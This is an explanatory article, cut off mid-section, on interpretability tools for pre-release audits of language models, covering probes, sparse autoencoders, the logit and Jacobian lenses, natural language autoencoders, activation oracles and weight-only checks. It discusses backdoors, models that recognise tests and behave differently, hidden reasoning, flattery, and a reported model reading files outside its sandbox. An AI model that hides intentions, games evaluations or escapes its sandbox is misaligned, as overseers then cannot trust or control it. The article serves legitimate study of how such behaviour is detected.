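# Interpretability tools in pre-deployment checks of language models

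## Why look inside a model before releasing it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. The engineers who train a model cannot tell what it will do by reading those numbers. So before a company releases a model, staff, outside specialists and other AI models test it by giving it questions and tasks and studying the answers. Interpretability is a branch of AI research whose researchers study the numbers inside the model and try to turn them into something a person can understand. By 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using both approaches in its release tests. How much interpretability adds to studying a model's answers is still disputed.

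### What a release check decides

Developers publish their test results in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the research institute Simula of how far outsiders can verify such documents, describes system cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their AI systems. Anthropic's recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is generally available with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside evaluators also tested versions of the model with and without training to avoid harmful answers. Their findings informed the risk ratings and the decision to launch.

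Much of that decision depends on thresholds that the company wrote down beforehand. For one threshold, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It could not tell with full confidence, and acted as if the answer were yes. For another, it had to judge whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a new weapon. It answered no, "with some uncertainty". A yes leads to real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may bypass them, and tighter security against theft of the model.

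The model itself may also misbehave, for instance by lying, cheating on tasks or breaking out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it works. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such misbehaviour as low, up from very low previously, and attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It assessed this risk mainly through an automated behavioural audit, in which two investigator models worked from about 2,100 written instructions and carried out about 4,100 investigations, most of them made up of many conversations. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts.

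None of this produces a pass mark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card that followed in November, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the marginal risk ratings "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but complains that outsiders can't tell what higher number would have changed a rating. People weigh interpretability findings in the same process, alongside the other evidence.

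### The parts of a model and the tools that read them

Training sets the model's **weights**, which are numbers that stay the same for every user and every conversation. The model splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes new numbers for each one, called **activations**. These last only while the model is working on that text.

The computation runs through a stack of **layers**. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the **residual stream**. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result to this vector. If *x* is the vector going into a layer and *f* is what the layer computes, the vector coming out is *x* + *f*(*x*) (this notation omits the earlier positions). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Since all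 the layers add to the same vector, researchers can inspect it halfway through the stack to get some idea of what the model has computed so far.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant with a particular style and limits.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher collects activations from texts labeled "honest" and "dishonest" and fits a direction *w* that separates the two groups. The probe's score for a new activation *x* is *w·x* plus a constant. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler method, which compares the average activation with and without the concept. Both methods rely on the hypothesis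 that a model stores a concept such as harmfulness as a direction in activation space.

In **steering**, the researcher adds a multiple of such a direction, a vector *v*, to the residual stream while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + *αv*, and observes how the output changes. This tests whether the direction affects the output, which a probe cannot do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, and a property can be readable from the activations without playing any part in what the model does.

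Individual neurons are poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without being given a concept to look for. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of these features, with nearly all the weights at zero. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that activate a feature and tries to name it.

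Sharkey and colleagues treat probes as an example of proposing a concept and searching the network for it, and autoencoders as an example of taking the network apart and asking what each part does. In a release check, an auditor who suspects a specific problem can build a probe for it, but one who does not know what might be wrong needs a tool that can reveal possible problems without a concept chosen in advance.

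A detector's **detection rate** is the share of bad cases it flags, and its **false-alarm rate** is the share of good cases it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold for flagging, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how common bad cases are. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest, and a probe has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 of the 100 dishonest ones and 999 of the honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right.

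**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still produce an unworkable number of false alarms at the threshold needed in practice.

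### The argument for inspection

A black-box check uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box check reads or changes its weights or activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for white-box checks. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could query them and read some documentation but do little else. The paper adds two categories of access. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output token. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

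A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt can take 10⁵⁰ forms, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets, including backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

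Suppose a tester draws 4,000 prompts at random from the traffic a model will meet after release, and sees no failures. The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 4,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail about 750 times a day. The bound also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real traffic and the model responds to both in the same way.

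Neither condition is safe to assume. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this account because it sells interpretability, and the account gives no evidence that looking inside the model would have caught the flattery. Anthropic's evidence is more convincing because it counts against the company's own tests. Outside evaluators, not the internal evaluations, caught the cybersecurity incidents mentioned above and a case in which the new model read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic concedes that its behavioural audit only thinly covers very long tasks and settings with several AI agents.

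There is good evidence that current models often recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. A model that behaves well only when tested would pass however many tests it was given. Anthropic says it added white-box methods to the card because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions during a behavioural assessment, and its written reasoning might not reflect them either.

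Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Testers have learned about models by reading it, but it may be becoming less useful for this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

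Outsiders can seldom examine a model's training data to try to learn what the model is disposed to do, because developers usually keep the data secret. Anthropic's card describes the training data in a sentence or two, as a proprietary mix of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Lee and colleagues list this secrecy among the obstacles to training-data attribution, a family of methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

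Whatever a model writes, it has to compute the answer, and anyone with access to the weights can record that computation. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

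The example is good, but I suspect it makes the method look more useful than it is. A capable model that has just read a user's description of their politics will almost certainly carry that information in its activations, so an auditor who finds it there still doesn't know whether the model acts on it. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form that this classifier can't detect. Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect. Several of the stronger advantages they list for white-box access have little to do with interpretability. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output and use that to construct attacks. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether a supposedly removed ability comes back.

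*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. The paper's reasons are that such testing yields concrete evidence about the system, works the same way whatever the system's internal design, and gives results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The disagreement is over the last claim, which is true of the prompts the auditor tried, provided the model does not behave differently for auditors. A result from inside the model may apply beyond the prompts anyone tried, but somebody still has to show that the pattern in the activations governs behaviour. Neither paper proposes dropping the other's kind of evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open in which contexts auditors need stronger access, and Casper and colleagues want it wherever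 the stakes call for more scrutiny.

Developers also object that outsiders with white-box access might leak the model. In response, Casper and colleagues propose what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person.

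### What "needs no training data" can mean

Neither arrangement has to include the training data. Casper and colleagues class the data as outside-the-box information, so an auditor can have all of a model's weights without having seen any of the text it was trained on. This makes a tool that "needs no training data" attractive, but the phrase can mean three different things.

Calling an interpretability tool "data-free" can mean that it does not need *the audited model's own* training data. This is true of nearly every interpretability tool, because its user can run the model on generic text from elsewhere. This is the sense that matters to an outside auditor, and "training-data-free inspection" is a convenient name for it. The term can also mean that the tool needs *no labelled examples*, so nobody has to collect honest and dishonest answers in advance. This is true of sparse autoencoders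 but not of probes. Or it can mean that the tool needs *no input text at all*, because it works on the weights alone.

| Tool | What it reads or changes | Audited model's training data? | Labelled examples? | Input text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens: reads a mid-layer activation as if it were the final output | Activations | No | No | Only the text under study |
| Jacobian lens: lists the words an activation tends, on average, to make the model say | Activations | No | No | Yes, generic text for the averaging |
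| Natural language autoencoder: one model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from them | Activations | No | No | Yes, generic text to train the pair |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | No | Yes, a large body of generic text |
| Probe | Activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | Activations | No | Usually, to find the vector | Yes |
| Weight-only checks | Weights | No | No | No |
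| Training-data attribution, for contrast | Weights or activations, with the data | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column of the table shows a gap in the argument for inspection. Activations exist only for texts that somebody has run through the model. If a backdoor responds to one odd phrase and no tester types it, the activations may look ordinary. Tools that read activations therefore have part of the same sampling problem they were meant to solve. They can extract more from each prompt than a behavioural test does, but someone still has to choose the prompts. Only a check on the weights avoids this problem entirely, and weights are much harder to interpret.

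An auditor without access to the training data may find a bad behaviour and be unable to trace it to a source. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training sets that found hateful material and child-abuse content which earlier checks had missed. Inspecting weights or activations would be a very indirect way to learn that the training data contained such material.

### Amodei's target for 2027

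Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is the best-known statement of what inspection might become. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that developers can look for deceit by talking to a model, as his company does. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative because of how they answer but is obviously unreliable. He wants something closer to a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit to break the safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI to follow a treatment. Formal versions of the scan would probably become part of how they test and deploy the most capable models.

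Amodei's evidence was promising but fell far short of that. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. When researchers amplified a single feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In a more relevant exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

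Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" to be true by 2027. He would personally "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which puts the full "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. He feared this would be too late, since he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even so, he opposed legally requiring such scans at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

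As of December 2026, the deadline for the goal is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. The tools are already in use. In its published roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic set 1 October 2026 as the target date for its work on systematic alignment assessments, and on 19 October it reported in a progress entry that interpretability methods had become an important part of these assessments.

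Lindsey explains that the Anthropic team behind the tools used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after the fact. This change could be a sign that the tools are now good enough to be worth deploying. It is also a step back from the complete understanding that the scanner image suggests. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including Lindsey, judged such understanding to be a considerable distance away.

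Using a tool in an assessment does not mean that it can reliably detect most problems. Some researchers doubt that reliable detection is even possible for deception. One objection, from *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, is that a search that finds no deception may have missed it. The September system card suggests a more immediate difficulty. Anthropic gave an investigator model a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model being assessed. Used this way, the tool can help explain a problem that other methods have found, but it has little chance of finding one that they missed.

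## How activations are turned into readable words

An activation from a large model is a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens turn that list into words using the same conversion the model applies after its last layer to pick the next token. They take little compute but give only a ranked list of single tokens. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles use another language model, trained to write about the activation. They produce whole sentences, but they take much more compute and there is more risk that the sentences are false.

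### The logit lens

To score the possible next tokens, a model first rescales its final vector, a step written "norm". It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the matrix has 50,257 rows. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

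The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the same steps on vectors from the middle of GPT-2. If *h* is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, the logit lens is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*)).

This is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 the results were often reasonable early guesses. After the words "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" partway through the stack, although the model's final prediction was a comma. (The real text went on with "billion".)

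nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the logit lens might work. Layers only add to the residual stream, so they can easily leave its existing contents in place. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could in principle do exactly the same computation while also rotating the residual stream vector at every layer. It would lose no information, yet the logit lens would produce gibberish, because *W*ᵤ fits only the coordinates of the final layer.

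Early layers often give gibberish. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show an example from the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, gives another example, from Google's open model Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top tokens in the lower layers included "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

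### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for the change of coordinates between layers. The method looks at how a small change in an activation would affect the model's later output. If one number in a mid-layer vector increases slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts every number in the final vector a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of these shifts. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in final number *i* per unit of change in mid-layer number *j*. The Jacobian treats the rest of the network as linear, which is accurate only for small changes.

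Write *h*ₗ(*t*) for the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, and *z*(*t′*) for the final vector at position *t′*. The lens uses the average Jacobian,

*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*) ],

where E stands for an average over many prompts, over all starting positions *t*, and over every position *t′* from *t* onwards. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, an auditor multiplies it by that matrix and then proceeds as before:

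J-lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)).

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If *J*ₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

A toy model with two numbers per vector, two words in its vocabulary and no normalisation shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. The row of *W*ᵤ for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "trap" is (0, 1). Halfway through the model, an auditor finds the activation *h* = (1, 0). The logit lens scores "cat" at 1 and "trap" at 0, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%, so it reads "cat". If the later layers swap the two coordinates, *J* is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and *Jh* = (0, 1). The J-lens then scores "cat" at 0 and "trap" at 1, so it reads "trap". This is correct because the later layers will turn *h* into the vector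 for "trap".

In the toy model the later layers do the same thing to every prompt, but in a real model their effect depends on the rest of the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it is using the concept in that prompt. Suppose that on prompt A the later layers send (1, 0) to (2, 1), because something in that text also pushes the model towards "cat", and that on prompt B they send it to (−2, 1). A lens built from prompt A alone would give "cat", which scores 2 against 1 for "trap". Averaging the two results cancels the effects specific to each prompt and leaves (0, 1), which gives "trap".

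The standard version averages over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the data developers first train language models on. As few as 10 passages were enough to beat the logit lens, and adding more helped only modestly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes added noise. Most of the computation goes into backward passes, which training software uses to calculate derivatives. Each passage needs one backward pass for every number in the vector, so a model with 5,000 numbers per vector would need 50,000 backward passes for 10 short passages. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, describes this as feasible even for the largest models.

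The average over later positions also matters. Nanda gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him, including basketball, before the rest of the sentence shows whether any of them will be needed. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens based only on the next word will tend to miss it. In the paper's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

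The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for the coordinates in a more obvious way, by training a translator for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicts the final output better than the other lenses do, but this makes it less useful for an audit, because an auditor can already see the model's answer and wants to know the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues tried all three lenses on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" did not rank first. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments before 58% of the way through.

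The researchers then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and the J-lens recovered these steps best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on four. They used only steps that a single token can name. The comparison is fair because all three lenses share that limit, but it gives little evidence about more complicated thoughts. "Blackmail", for instance, is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows it as "black".

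As with probes, a word in a readout might play no part in what the model does. To test this, the researchers swap concepts. Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ. They measure how much of the activation lies along the directions for two words, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, gives an example in which Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude normally answers 8, but it answers 6 when "spider" is swapped for "ant", although neither word appears in the question or the answer. *J-Space* reports a larger test that swapped concepts such as France and China across various questions. The answer changed to match in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength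 of the swap. A readout therefore often shows concepts that the model is using, but an auditor can't assume so in a particular case.

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, repeated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and was persuaded that the J-lens works better than the logit lens. He expects it to help suggest hypotheses but produce many false positives. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a far smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size. Even in those large models, the readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

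### Natural language autoencoders

A J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) aimed for full descriptions of activations instead. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the original's information.

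The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector and includes a placeholder token. Every token enters a language model as a vector, and the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, about 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into a guess at the activation, *ĥ*.

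A plain copy of the language model can't serve as the verbalizer, because it hasn't been trained to read a mid-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off passages of generic text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read the passages and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activations, so the verbalizer starts by imitating one model's guesses about the workings of another. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

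In the second stage the two models train together to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the real activation and the guess:

loss = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the real activations as targets. The verbalizer needs a different method because its output is a series of separate word choices, which can't be adjusted gradually. The researchers use reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each back into a vector. The smaller the reconstruction error, the higher the description's reward. Training then raises the probability of descriptions that did better than the others in their group. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point, which helps keep the text readable. *Evaluating and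 Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such run on the open model Qwen3-8B, with 500 rounds of training and groups of eight descriptions.

Researchers report the quality of the result as the **fraction of variance explained**. It compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, *m*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *m*‖².

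The fraction of variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than guessing the mean. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which are equally common. Their mean is (0.6, 0), so the squared distance of *h* = (0.6, 0.8) from the mean is 0.8² = 0.64. If the reconstructor outputs (0.2, 0.3) after the warm start, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 and the fraction is 1 − 0.41/0.64, or about 0.36. If it outputs (0.6, 0.4) after reinforcement learning, the squared error falls to 0.16 and the fraction rises to 0.75. For a real NLA, the researchers average both the squared error and the squared distance from the mean over many activations before dividing.

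These invented figures are fairly close to the real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 from the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount.

A figure like 0.8 is easy to overinterpret. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the pair is trained to improve this same quantity. The formula rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not they are true, and NLAs do make false statements. Variance also doesn't measure importance. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the J-lens can read and a remainder. The readable part typically held only 6–7% of the variance, yet the model's ability to name the concept depended almost entirely on it. An NLA could explain 80% of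 the variance and still leave out a part that small.

The two models might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes by very little. On one set of classification questions, the score for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

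### Editing a description to change what the model writes

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

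The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original).

Subtracting removes whatever the two reconstructions have in common, including shared errors, and leaves a direction that stands for the edit. They then steered the model with it, at the line break only:

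*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Dividing Δ by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* puts the change on the same scale as the activation, so *α* = 0.5 means a change half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other completions were garbled, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

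This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan and that the edit replaced it, because a vector made from text full of the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions, changing only "reward" to "penalty". Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and it did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

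A simpler intervention, replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain some of the larger model's failures.

### Activation oracles

An auditor can't ask an NLA questions. The NLA describes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not include what the auditor wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary English, such as whether the sentiment of the text is positive.

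The oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The activations enter after its second layer, by addition. If *h*ᵢ is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and *v*ᵢ is the activation to be read, the new vector is

*h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ *v*ᵢ/‖*v*ᵢ‖.

The added vector always has the same length as the vector already there, which puts activations from different layers on a common scale. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also tried the NLA method of replacing the placeholder's vector at the input. Every run on Qwen3-8B that used this method did significantly worse, though they did not test this formally.

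To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to a model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions made from seven existing sets of labelled text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The answers for this last task come from the text itself, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. For the other two tasks, someone must already know what the activation should contain.

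An auditor most needs an oracle for questions that nobody can answer in advance, so the oracle has to generalise from questions with known answers. It may also work out from the activations roughly what the text said and answer as any reader of that text would, without having learned anything more about the model. Bauer and colleagues designed new training questions to make this harder. They took passages of a model's written reasoning and had another model split each one in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change helped more than any other they made, raising the score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a set of tests where 0 means chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435.

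Even yes/no answers can mislead, because the oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Bauer and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" instead of just taking its answer, so the scores contained a good deal of relevant information that the answers did not show.

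Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a more basic problem with asking, because the question itself suggests an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess yes. An NLA output that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence. But an auditor with a specific worry may wait a long time for an NLA output that mentions it.

Researchers can also fine-tune a trained verbalizer into an oracle. Bauer and colleagues expect this to become the better route, but the evidence so far is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results starting from a verbalizer than from an untrained copy of the model, but more NLA training did not always help. Starting from a model trained only to reproduce the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute.

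### The data each tool uses

All four tools can do without the audited model's training data, but they differ a great deal in what they need instead.

| Tool | What someone must make first | Text used to make it | Labels or known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | None | None |
| J-lens | One matrix per layer | About 1,000 generic passages of 128 tokens | None |
| NLA | Two trained language models | For the Claude versions, about 95% generic text and 5% conversations with earlier Claude models | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 for the warm start, then none |
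| Activation oracle | One fine-tuned language model | About 65 million tokens of generic text, conversations and labelled examples | Yes, for the questions about instructions and the yes/no questions |

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) classes the J-lens as training-free, since computing an average involves no training. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. NLAs take far more computing to train. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 such processors, or 576 processor-hours. NLAs are also slow to use because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

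A developer may not have to train a new verbalizer for each version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the variance explained. Karvonen and colleagues likewise trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then used them on fine-tuned ones. An auditor can still have a reason to train a new verbalizer from a copy of the suspect model, because the copy retains some of what that model learned from data the auditor has never seen.

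## Checks that use only the weights

An auditor's findings from activations depend on which texts the auditor runs through the model. A check on the weights alone avoids this dependence, and it also lets an auditor examine a model from an untrusted supplier without running it.

Weights are hard to interpret partly because many different sets of them produce exactly the same behavior. In an attention head, the part of a layer that selects which earlier positions to draw on, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. If each were a single number, 2 and 3 would have the same effect as 4 and 1.5, but an auditor comparing the numbers one by one would see two different models. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, listed such equivalences for a complete language model. They then built a graph metanetwork,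 a network that takes another model's weights as a graph and gives the same answer for equivalent sets. They trained it on collections of small language models to predict the mix of text each model was trained on and to find the weights that fine-tuning had changed. In finding the changed weights, its error was half that of earlier graph metanetworks. They present both tasks as small-scale stand-ins for questions an auditor might ask.

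### Grouping the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix is the easiest one to relate to words, because each of its rows belongs to one token. **Singular value decomposition** (SVD) rewrites this matrix as

*W* = *USV*ᵀ.

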